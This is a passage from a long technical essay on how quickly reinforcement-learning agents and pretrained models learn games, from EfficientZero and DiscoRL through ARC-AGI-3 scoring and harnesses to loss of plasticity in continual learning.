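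AlphaZero's search relies on the exact rules of the game, whereas MuZero learns a model and searches in that. The model predicts only the reward, the value of the situation and which actions look promising, because the search doesn't need a prediction of the next screen.

MuZero was very strong with billions of frames and weak with few. On Atari 100k, its mean is 0.56 and its median 0.23. EfficientZero (2021) made several changes and raised these to about 1.95 and 1.1. Its training objective, which its 2024 successor keeps, has four parts:

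$$\mathcal{L}_t = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_R(u_t, r_t) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_P(\pi_t, p_t) + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_V(z_t, v_t) + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_G(s_{t+1}, \hat{s}_{t+1})$$

Each part measures a mismatch that training tries to shrink, and the λ values set how much each one counts.

- The first compares the real reward u with the reward r that the model predicted.
- The second compares the action probabilities π that came out of the search with the probabilities p that the network gave before searching. This is AlphaZero's trick of learning from its own search.
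- The third does the same for the value of the situation, where z comes from the search and v from the network.
- The fourth compares s, the network's code for the frame that really came next, with ŝ, the code that the model predicted.

EfficientZero trains its model to predict the representation of the next frame, which MuZero does not do. In most frames of most games the reward is zero, so a model that learns only from rewards and values gets very little information from two hours of play. With the added objective, the model can learn about the effects of its actions from every frame. EfficientZero made other changes too, so this one doesn't account for the whole improvement.

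EfficientZero V2 also deals with stale data. The steps the agent stored early on came from a poor policy, so the rewards that followed them understate what a better policy could have earned from the same position. The agent therefore searches from the old position with its current network. It estimates the value of each line it explores by adding the predicted rewards along the line to the predicted value at its end, and the average of these estimates becomes the new training target. Early in training, when the model is still inaccurate, the agent uses the rewards it actually received instead.

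### Scores from 2020 to 2026

| Agent | Year | Main method | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2020 | practice in a world model | 0.33 | – | – |
| MuZero | 2020 | search over a learned model | 0.56 | 0.23 | – |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | search over a learned model | 1.95 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | practice in a world model | 1.12 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| BBF | 2023 | heavy replay | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
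| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | search over a learned model | 2.43 | 1.29 | – |
| Simulus | February 2025 | practice in a world model | 1.65 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | August 2026 | heavy replay, several networks | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Five-network BBF | November 2026 | heavy replay, several networks | – | – | 0.96 |

Chen and colleagues' agent has the best mean and median of the agents from 2025 and 2026, and it beat the tester on 14 of the 26 games. Their comparison leaves out EfficientZero V2, which is ahead on both measures. Their agent's lead over BBF in the interquartile mean is tiny, and small differences on this test mean little. *MINT* (2026) notes that EfficientZero's published figures come from three runs per game, compared with 50 for BBF.

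Results also vary a lot from game to game. EfficientZero V2 beat the tester on 15 games but scored below 0.35 on ten others. On Breakout it got 400 points, against the tester's 30.5. On Private Eye, a detective game with a long search for clues, it got 100, against the tester's 69,571.

It scored zero in Freeway. Random play also scores zero there, because a chicken that moves at random never gets across the road. An agent that never earns a point has no reward to learn from, however many times it replays its experience.

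The HackAtari participants scored far below the tester in Breakout and Pong, and an agent with under two hours of play now beats a casual player with half an hour of play at both games. Machines no longer need weeks of practice at games that mostly reward quick reactions to things on the screen. The remaining gap on Atari is mostly in games where the player has to explore or plan before scoring any points.

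Csaba and colleagues found something similar in their grid games with unstated rules. EfficientZero V2, one of the two from-scratch agents that were so slow to win a level for the first time, took a median of 40 steps to win again. This was close to the human 32, while the DQN-type agent took 189. Most of EfficientZero V2's extra experience went into finding out how the game worked.

### Learning the learning rule

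All of these agents learn by rules that people wrote, such as the Bellman update. In *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025), a machine found the rule instead. The system, DiscoRL, has two levels of learning.

On the lower level, many agents each play in their own environment. An ordinary agent adjusts its network to reduce an error that its designers defined, like the four-part one above. In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the "meta-network", defines the error for all the agents. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and outputs targets for the agent to adjust towards. The meta-network's weights are random at first, so the agents learn nothing useful.

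On the upper level, the researchers measure how well the agents do after learning this way and calculate how to change the meta-network so that future agents do better. Over many rounds, the meta-network gets better at training agents. The agents also make extra predictions with no preassigned meaning, and the meta-network determines what they are used for. Some turned out to signal upcoming large rewards.

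The team found one rule, Disco57, using the 57 Atari games, then applied it unchanged to two sets of games not used to find it: ProcGen, which has program-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. They then found a second rule, Disco103, using all three sets, and tried both rules on Crafter (a simplified Minecraft), the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that the rules beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks, and more varied training environments produced a stronger rule.

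The idea had worked on a smaller scale before. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues learned a rule from toy environments alone, and agents using it made real progress on Atari games.

DiscoRL carries over a way of learning but no knowledge about games. An agent that uses it in Sokoban still starts with random weights and has to learn that boxes can be pushed.

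### Why people are quick

People seldom learn a new game from scratch. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Pedro Tsividis and colleagues had people play games including Frostbite for about 15 minutes and compared their progress with that of a DQN-type agent. Most people improved within minutes. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo, people who had first read the instructions or watched someone else play for a couple of minutes did better from their first attempt. The agents on the Atari test cannot use either kind of help.

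In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much people rely on what things look like. They gave 40 people a simple platform game with no instructions, in which a robot has to reach a princess. The players finished in about a minute, using about 3,000 key presses. Another 40 people played the same game with new textures that made ladders and enemies unrecognisable, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 key presses. A reinforcement learning agent built for games with rare rewards needed about 4 million actions for either version, because it had no prior knowledge of what a ladder looks like.

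The main experiment used a harder game and hid different kinds of clue one at a time. People took about two minutes on the original and more than 20 with all the clues hidden. Hiding the purpose of an object, such as a key, slowed them less than hiding more general clues, such as which parts of the screen were objects and whether things that looked alike behaved alike.

So familiar appearances can make people ten times faster, but they don't explain the whole difference between people and the agent. In the simpler game, the agent still needed about 600 times as many actions as people who played without the usual textures. But even in the hardest version, players still had some prior knowledge. They expected the game to have a goal, and they expected to control something on the screen.

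*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake and colleagues, argues that human learning depends on a small set of early concepts, including object persistence and goals, which are also on Chollet's list. People build on these concepts to form models of why things happen, which lets them reuse parts of what they know in new combinations.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses the Atari game Frostbite as its running example. DQN had scored less than a tenth of the human level on it after about 900 hours of play. The paper also lists new goals that a person who has learned the game could take on at once, such as finishing with the lowest possible score or beating a friend by a narrow margin. A DQN trained to maximise points would have to start learning again for each one.

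Scores on Frostbite have since improved a lot. BBF reaches a human-normalised score of 0.54 after less than two hours of play, with no built-in concept of an object or a goal. The point about new goals still applies to agents like BBF, because their value estimates all refer to one reward.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, put the argument into mathematical form. Let e be what a player has observed, Ω₁ a model of the particular game, and Ω₂, Ω₃ and so on more and more general knowledge. Then:

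$$P(\Omega \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega_1)\, P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2) \cdots P(\Omega_n \mid \Omega_{n+1})$$

How strongly the player should believe in a model depends on how well it fits the observations and how plausible it was beforehand, given general knowledge. Suppose a player picks up a key and a door opens. If keys open doors in this game, the door was certain to open. Otherwise, it had a 10% chance of opening. A player who already gave the idea a 50% chance is now about 91% sure of it. A player who considered it one of a thousand equally likely ideas is only about 1% sure, and has to see the same thing three more times to be as confident as the first player. Real games have many rules, and a player without prior expectations needs these extra observations for each of them.

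Ying and colleagues add that people choose what to observe. From infancy, they try things out to see which of their ideas is right. People can also learn to cope in places where the usual rules of physics don't hold, so their expectations aren't fixed.

### Giving machines prior knowledge

If this kind of knowledge makes people learn quickly, agents that have some of it should learn faster. Tsividis and colleagues tested this with EMPA (the Explore, Model, Plan Agent) in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021).

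EMPA starts with concepts such as objects, other agents, collisions and goals. As it plays, it updates the probabilities of possible rules for what happens when two kinds of object meet. It chooses actions by simulating plans under the rules that are currently likely, and it seeks out object interactions whose outcomes it can't yet predict. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as fast as people, in minutes of play.

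EMPA has a big advantage, however. The games are written in a simple description language made for the purpose, and EMPA searches the rules this language can express, so the correct ones are always included. When Csaba and colleagues ran EMPA on their own games, which use the same language, it solved 64% of the levels, fewer than people but more than twice as many as the DQN-type agent. Most of the pretrained language models they tested came closer than EMPA to the human pattern of discovery, although nobody had hand-coded game concepts into them.

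In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) give a language model a list of the objects on the screen, and the model writes a short Python program that plays the game. After each attempt, the model revises the program based on what happened and the score.

In Pong, one early program steered the paddle to the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. In response, the model changed the program to aim for where the ball would be five time steps later, and the score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game. Reaching that score took seven calls to the model and 25,312 steps of play. Across six Atari games, the method beat PPO on all six when PPO had 100,000 steps, and on three when PPO had 20 million.

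These figures make the method look a little better than it is. Ahmed and colleagues report the best game out of as many as 20 per run, and 72% of the attempts scored below the best program found so far. The programs also receive a ready-made list of objects, which the PPO agents lacked if they learned from pixels as usual. And the large language model's training data almost certainly included text about Pong. Still, the useful revision was one a person would think of, and no agent trained from scratch could have made it after one bad game.

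### Whether childhood should count

This suggests an objection to the comparison at the start of this section. A human adult learning an unfamiliar game has been prepared by hundreds of millions of years of evolution and by a childhood, while the agent has had no preparation. If that preparation counts as training, then counting only the human's minutes of play is unfair to the agent.

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 waking hours by the age of 20, which is 126 times the 926 hours that a HackAtari agent spent on one game. If those hours count as training, a person learning a first Atari game is a much less efficient learner than the agent.

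But a person goes through childhood only once, whereas an agent that has spent 926 hours on Pong has to spend another 926 on Breakout. By the 127th game, the agent would have used more experience than the person. Compared with agents that need only 1.85 hours per game, the person would have to learn some 63,000 games to have used less experience. However, those 117,000 hours of childhood also taught the person to talk, cook and cross a road, and none of them need have involved a video game.

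Evolution's contribution is harder to convert into hours of experience. The human genome has about three billion letters, which can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. It can contain a good way of learning and some early expectations about the world, but not finished skills for games that didn't exist. DiscoRL is a rough machine equivalent of evolving a way of learning, in which many agents learn and the learning rule carries over to the next generation. Lake and colleagues take no position on whether children are born with their basic concepts or acquire them early, which makes no difference for an adult playing Frostbite, who has them either way.

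Machines also have experience that isn't counted. Before Csaba and colleagues ran their DQN-type agent, they tried 256 combinations of settings for each game, and none of that play counts toward the agent's total. Researchers have also been adjusting their algorithms on the same Atari games for more than a decade.

People often infer from how fast adults learn that the brain must have a better learning algorithm than today's agents, but the inference fails because every adult has already spent a childhood learning. Still, a person can pick up a new game in an evening, and an agent trained from scratch usually can't. The person's earlier learning partly explains this ability but doesn't make it any less real.

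Pretrained agents also use earlier experience to learn new tasks quickly, but theirs comes from text rather than a childhood. They discover how to win an unfamiliar game about as quickly as people do, which is some evidence that broad earlier experience accounts for much of the human advantage in learning speed, whether the learner is a brain or a neural network.

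## Working out an unfamiliar game during play

When a pretrained agent learns an unfamiliar game quickly, it uses in-context adaptation, with its weights fixed, whereas a neural network normally learns by changing its weights.

### Learning with fixed weights

Suppose a machine has two levers. One always gives a point and the other never does, and a coin toss before each round of ten pulls decides which is which. A network whose only input is the machine's appearance can't average more than 5 points a round, because the machine looks the same either way.

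A network with a memory of its own pulls and their results can be trained over thousands of rounds, with its total score in each round as the reward. The best policy is to pull either lever, then stay with it if it gives a point and switch if it doesn't. This earns 10 points half the time and 9 the other half, or 9.5 on average. Because the lever that gives points changes every round, the trained weights encode a procedure for finding it rather than a record of which one it is.

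In most tasks, the network can't score on a step it uses to experiment. Training will teach it to experiment only if the reward covers enough later steps to make up for the lost points.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team demonstrated on a large scale that an agent can work out an unfamiliar game during play. Their agent, AdA, moves through a simulated 3D world in first person. Each task has a goal, such as holding a certain object, but some of the rules for what happens when objects touch are hidden. Two objects might merge into the one the agent needs, or they might destroy each other. The agent gets several trials at each task, and the world resets between trials while its memory carries over.

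The team trained AdA by reinforcement learning on a vast range of computer-generated tasks. A program picked tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, because the agent learns little from tasks it always or never solves. The network was a transformer that could use a long stretch of the agent's past experience, and larger networks with longer memories adapted better.

The researchers then tested AdA on 30 hand-designed tasks that they had kept out of training. It typically used the early trials to try out objects and the later ones to repeat what had worked, and it improved over a few minutes about as quickly as human players did. The comparison somewhat overstates AdA's ability, because it had trained only in that one world, with its physics and its kind of rule. It could adapt to new tasks within that world but couldn't have played a different kind of game, such as chess.

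### Games without instructions

This ability is hard to test in a pretrained model because its training data may describe the game. In 2025, Ying and colleagues proposed using suites of "novel games" with new underlying structures, which designers would keep replacing as old ones became familiar. The closest widely used test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet, launched in March 2026.

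ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. Each shows a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and the player can use some subset of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Players are not told what the keys do or what counts as winning. AI models are told little more than that this is a game, that the goal is to win and that they should reply with an action. The games are turn-based, so nothing moves while the player thinks.

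The foundation set up a game studio to build them. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They relied only on the expectations that Chollet attributes to everyone, such as the persistence of objects and simple geometry. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. To check that two games really differed, the studio asked whether one program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both.

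Random play rarely wins a level, because the studio generally rejected any level that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries. It was more lenient with tutorials, and random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 tries. An agent that starts from random weights and learns only from winning would almost never see a reward, as in Freeway.

One such agent, StochasticGoose by Tufa Labs, got the top score in an early trial of the format in the summer of 2025, with 12.58% on three hidden games. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, so it could learn long before its first win. *ARC-AGI-3* describes it and the runner-up as informed searches meant to find a winning combination by chance.

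### The scoring rule

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the agent took. ARC Prize's documentation gives the level score as:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If people need 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the level score is its square, 1%. An agent that takes 12 gets (10/12)², or 69%. One that takes 9 would get 123%, but the score is capped at 115%. The technical report prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text also gives the maximum as 115%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, and neither does running code that doesn't interact with the game.

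The baseline comes from members of the public who played each game once, usually about ten per game, at a test centre in San Francisco. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the players who finished, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's number of actions, and the cap was 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April.

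Suppose four people finish a level in 8, 9, 12 and 20 actions. The old baseline would be 9 actions and the new one 12, so an agent that takes 12 actions would have scored 56% before the change and would score 100% now. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck had mattered too much under the old baseline. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blind, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution.

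Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An agent that clears the first four at human speed and fails the last gets 10/15, or 67%. The overall score is the average of the game scores, each capped at 100%.

### Three ways to fail

The best models of March 2026 scored almost nothing on the 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation keeps hidden and uses to test commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI did no better that spring.

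In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of two of those newer models, along with their written reasoning. Coding agents first compared each run with a written solution, and a person then checked the findings. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner. Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key turned the bucket and by step 6 that another poured paint. It never worked out how to combine the two actions to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

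The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong or Breakout, and wasted actions testing moves that only made sense in those games. Human players make analogies too, but the models tended to base a complete theory of the game on a slight resemblance.

The most instructive failure was Opus 4.7's on the second level of ka59. It had cleared the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, a mistake that didn't matter there. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept a version of its theory, clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered. The Pong agents that had tracked the opponent's paddle failed in a similar way, because winning had confirmed a wrong idea. Unlike those agents, Opus put its idea into words, so people could see exactly when it went wrong.

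Opus 4.7 quickly settled on one theory of a game and kept it whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 generated more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then switched to theories based on Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi.

### Letting the model remember

Some of this confusion came from the harness, the software that decides what a model sees on each turn, what it can remember and which tools it can use. The foundation had deliberately chosen a plain one.

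After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, OpenAI looked into why it hadn't done better. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports two causes. First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Second, once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could look back on at most 42 frames, while people take about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of vc33, one of the public games.

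OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning between turns and a summary replaced the older part of the record when it grew too long. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to reinterpret the game from the beginning every turn. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

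OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones. But the comparison used the same model and games and changed only the memory, and a threefold difference is hard to put down to chance. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn came from having its reasoning erased between moves, which never happened to the people in the test centre.

### Writing the rules down

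Memory can't have been the only problem, because newer models also improved on the plain harness. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebraic notation, worked out equations for reflections by itself, and solved five games that no model had solved before.

GPT-6 Astra took this further in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. The model can easily carry such a compact description from one turn to the next. It can also use the rules to make definite predictions and check them against the next frame, which it couldn't do with only a vague sense that the game resembles Tetris.

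Other researchers have the model write its guess at the game's rules as a program that takes a frame and an action and returns the next frame. The model runs the program on every move so far and revises it if a predicted frame differs from the one that appeared. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the model can use it to search for a winning sequence of actions and play only that sequence in the real game.

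The scoring rule counts only actions taken in the game, so the model can test any number of guesses against forty recorded steps, or search through a million imagined moves, without adding to its count. The program does the same job as Dreamer's world model, but Dreamer needs a lot of play to train its network, whereas a program can be right after a handful of observations if the model proposes the right rule.

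The *Twin* system mentioned earlier works this way. *Schema* (2026) also has an agent write programs that model the unknown game, and tests this approach on all 183 levels of the public set. A team at Duke University built a simpler system in which the model uses Python to search its own history. It solved the three games that were public at the time in about as many actions as people take.

Code helps small models too. In June, Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in the foundation's competition with a freely available model of 27 billion weights that plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize notes that the team's handmade tools hurt the model's performance, and that it did better when it improvised. The third-placed entry included a framework for proposing several actions and choosing between them, but its best run had the framework switched off.

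The Tufa team credited its progress to better base models and to showing the model the board as an image as well as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* goes further, claiming in its subtitle that "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". That can't be true of every game and model. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 with the Duke harness, and the foundation concluded that reading the grid had not been the obstacle.

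### The scores by December

The foundation now tests models in two ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI had proposed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

On 4 December, the foundation published the results of its 2026 competition, along with newer scores for commercial models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both figures for several of them:

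| Model | Released | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. It is presumably the adapter score, as it is for the other models in the last column.

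ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. More thinking made the model cheaper to run because it needed fewer turns. On the standard harness, the full test cost $48,090 at medium effort, where the model scored 38.6%, and $26,098 at maximum effort, where it scored 62.7%. With the adapter, effort made little difference, and every setting from medium up scored above 98%.

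The competition has much harsher conditions. Entries run offline on fully private games, with one graphics processor and nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

### Model or harness

Whether 99.9% or 62.7% is the better score for describing GPT-6 Astra depends on what one wants to know. The foundation originally held that the official leaderboard should use no special harness, since a generally intelligent system wouldn't need outside help with a new task. In its tests, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games and then ran them on the others. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, tr87, but left it at 0% on another, bp35. A harness can therefore contain a good deal of its designers' knowledge about what kind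 of game to expect, and the designers then deserve part of the credit for the score.

That objection applies strongly to a harness full of game strategies but very little to one that preserves the model's own thoughts. The adapter contains no information about any game. It keeps only what the model itself produced while playing, just as people remember their own thoughts from a game. The higher figure is therefore fairer for comparing a machine with people. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies because it treats every model alike, and The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended it on those grounds when OpenAI published its July result.

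A more worrying possibility is that companies trained their models on large numbers of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs of this with the earlier puzzle tests. Given a grid of plain integers, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to them by the colours those puzzles use, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test. The foundation makes the hidden games unlike the public ones so that memorised solutions are useless, but practice on thousands of made-up games could still teach a model good habits for this type of game, as AdA's training did. The scores alone can't show how much of the improvement came from such practice. DiG-bench and Learn2Play Bench offer some reassurance, because they use different kinds of games and pretrained agents came close to people on those too.

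### What a perfect score means

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. Across the 25 public games, its table adds up to 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, or 42%. All ten players solved r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

A score of 100% therefore describes a player who finishes every game and is about as efficient on each level as the typical person who got that far. On the last levels, those people are a select few, and on bp35 the baseline for the final level comes from the slower of two players. A score of 99.9% is well above that of the average tester, who would probably score around half that.

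Critics made the same point when AI scores were still close to zero. A forum user called momom2 accused the foundation of something close to p-hacking (choosing a measure to get a desired result). The user objected that it compared models with people who had succeeded, squared the shortfall, gave most weight to the hardest levels and refused harnesses that would obviously help. The user also estimated the average human score at 40% to 80% and made the good prediction that the test would become fairly trivial once models learned to organise their own work as a harness does.

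The early scores were low mostly because the models failed to finish levels, not because of the squaring. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level an agent finishes is worth at least 4%. A model that finished every level at that slow pace would have scored 4% overall, but the best score in March was 0.5%. One drawback of the cut-off is that an agent stopped on one level never reaches the next, where it might have been quick.

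Counting only actions also favours machines in one respect. The people in the test centre earned $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session and had no reason to be sparing with key presses. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker for a person than thinking it through. A model can deliberate at length before every move, and the rule rewards it for doing so. Some of the 96% must reflect this difference in style, so the figure is much stronger evidence that Astra learns the rules than that it needs less information than a person to learn them, for which the evidence is weak.

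The measure also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human players roughly $130 for a session of about nine games, or less than $20 per game even with the bonus. Prices for a given level of AI performance have been falling fast, so this difference may not last.

### Long games and real time

The games researcher Julian Togelius and co-authors have set a harder standard, which is to learn any commercial video game in the time a person would spend playing it. They argue that this is out of reach for AI. A typical ARC-AGI-3 attempt takes a person seven or eight minutes. A commercial game can take dozens of hours, usually keeps running while the player thinks, and may involve a 3D world, a story and other players.

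Models have since become better at playing long games. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed using only the screen image, and has beaten the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer. It also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. The Slay the Spire 2 win is the most relevant to Togelius's argument, although the training data will have included plenty about the first game. Pokémon FireRed is more than twenty years old and has many guides online, so finishing it shows persistence over a long task more than an ability to discover rules.

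All of these games pause until the player acts. In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, a model that takes two seconds to choose an action misses 120 frames. This may partly explain why trained PPO agents beat pretrained models on most of the games in AtariBench. Systems built for real-time games, such as OpenAI Five and Dreamer, have generally needed long practice to act quickly enough.

A model that thinks slowly can still play a fast game by writing a program to play for it, as in the Pong experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. Similarly, a person learning to drive thinks hard about each movement at first and later not at all. But a few Atari games are very different from any commercial game. On the evidence of these systems, Togelius and co-authors are still right about long real-time games, but their claim already looks doubtful for games that wait for the player to move.

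Pretrained agents can now work out the rules and goal of a small unfamiliar game in about as many moves as a person, closing the gap that seemed widest in early 2026. Agents that start from random weights have done nothing comparable, and AdA managed it only inside the world it trained in. ARC Prize points out that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed, predictable rules and a definite end. It intends its next test, ARC-AGI-4, to focus on inventing new ideas.

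ARC-AGI-3 also measures each game separately. GPT-6 Astra's notes last until the end of a game, and its weights do not change from the first game to the 55th. The people in San Francisco played about nine games in a session, and they could use what they learned in the first game, such as the habit of trying every key before doing anything else, in the later ones.

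## Continuing to learn without losing old skills

For nearly every system described so far, from KataGo to GPT-6 Astra, engineers train a network and then use it with its weights fixed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this pattern "train-then-fix" in *Position*, a paper about agents in everyday use. They trace it from the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s through AlphaGo to software that steers balloons in the stratosphere.

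Engineers have a practical reason to stop training a finished network. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that further training on new data usually changes the network either too much or too little. The most common solution is to train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together, which may cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model.

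If engineers simply let a network keep learning, it loses skills it already has and also gradually loses the ability to gain new ones.

### Forgetting

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, which they called catastrophic interference. It happens because every skill in a network uses the same weights.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1, and it multiplies each weight by its own input and adds the results. It has learned task A, where the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 0. Training on B lowers the first weight to 0 but can't change the second, because the second weight's input is 0. The network now gets B right but answers 1 on A. Weights of 0 and 2 would have solved both tasks, but training on B alone never raises the second weight.

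The obvious fix is to keep mixing in examples of A, as DQN's replay memory does. Researchers have also tried penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, training the network to keep matching its own old answers, and adding new weights for each task. All of these methods have drawbacks. For example, stored examples take up space, and a network that protects its old weights is less able to learn new tasks. Researchers call this conflict between keeping old skills and learning new ones the stability-plasticity dilemma.

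### Networks that stop being able to learn

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning new things. Psychologists noticed around 2000 that small networks could lose it. A Nature paper by Dohare and colleagues in August 2024 gave the first large, systematic demonstration of this loss with modern methods.

Their main test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two of its 1,000 categories apart, such as cats and houses, which allows about half a million possible tasks. The network went through 1,200 training images 250 times, classified 200 new ones, and then moved on to another pair. The researchers tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting could not lower its score, and later pairs were no harder than earlier ones. If the score fell, the network had become worse at learning.

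On early tasks the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The preprint, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Changing the learning rate altered when the decline began but didn't prevent it.

In a second test, researchers trained a network on five categories from another image collection, CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time until it had all 100. They kept training it on the old categories too, again to rule out forgetting. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same categories. Earlier learning helped at first, but after 40 categories it began to hurt, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

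The third test used reinforcement learning. The PPO algorithm trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to move forwards while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The ant did well until the first change, then got worse and worse. PPO failed even when the friction never changed. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, so the data change whenever its behaviour does, even if its environment stays the same.

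Most units in the failing networks had gone dormant, meaning they were almost never active. In common types of network, a unit that always outputs zero gets no error signal, so training can't revive it. The units that still worked had become too similar, and the weights had grown large.

### Continual backpropagation

A new network has small random weights, so its units all do slightly different things. Ordinary training uses up this variety and never replaces it. Dohare and colleagues' algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps adding a little. At each training step it does the following:

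1. It updates all the weights in the usual way.
2. It updates a usefulness score for every hidden unit.
3. It sets aside any unit younger than a "maturity threshold", which was 100 updates in the ImageNet test and 1,000 in the CIFAR-100 test.
4. It resets a tiny fraction of the remaining units in each layer, starting with the lowest score.

The score of unit i is a running average:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\, u_i + (1-\eta)\, |h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

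Here h is the unit's output, the w values are its weights to units in the next layer, and η is 0.99, so the score changes slowly. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 contributes 2 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.06. The second unit is more active but has less effect on the next layer, so the algorithm would replace it first.

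To reset a unit, the algorithm draws new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit can't disturb what the network has already learned. The unit also starts with a score of zero, so without the maturity threshold the algorithm would immediately reset it again.

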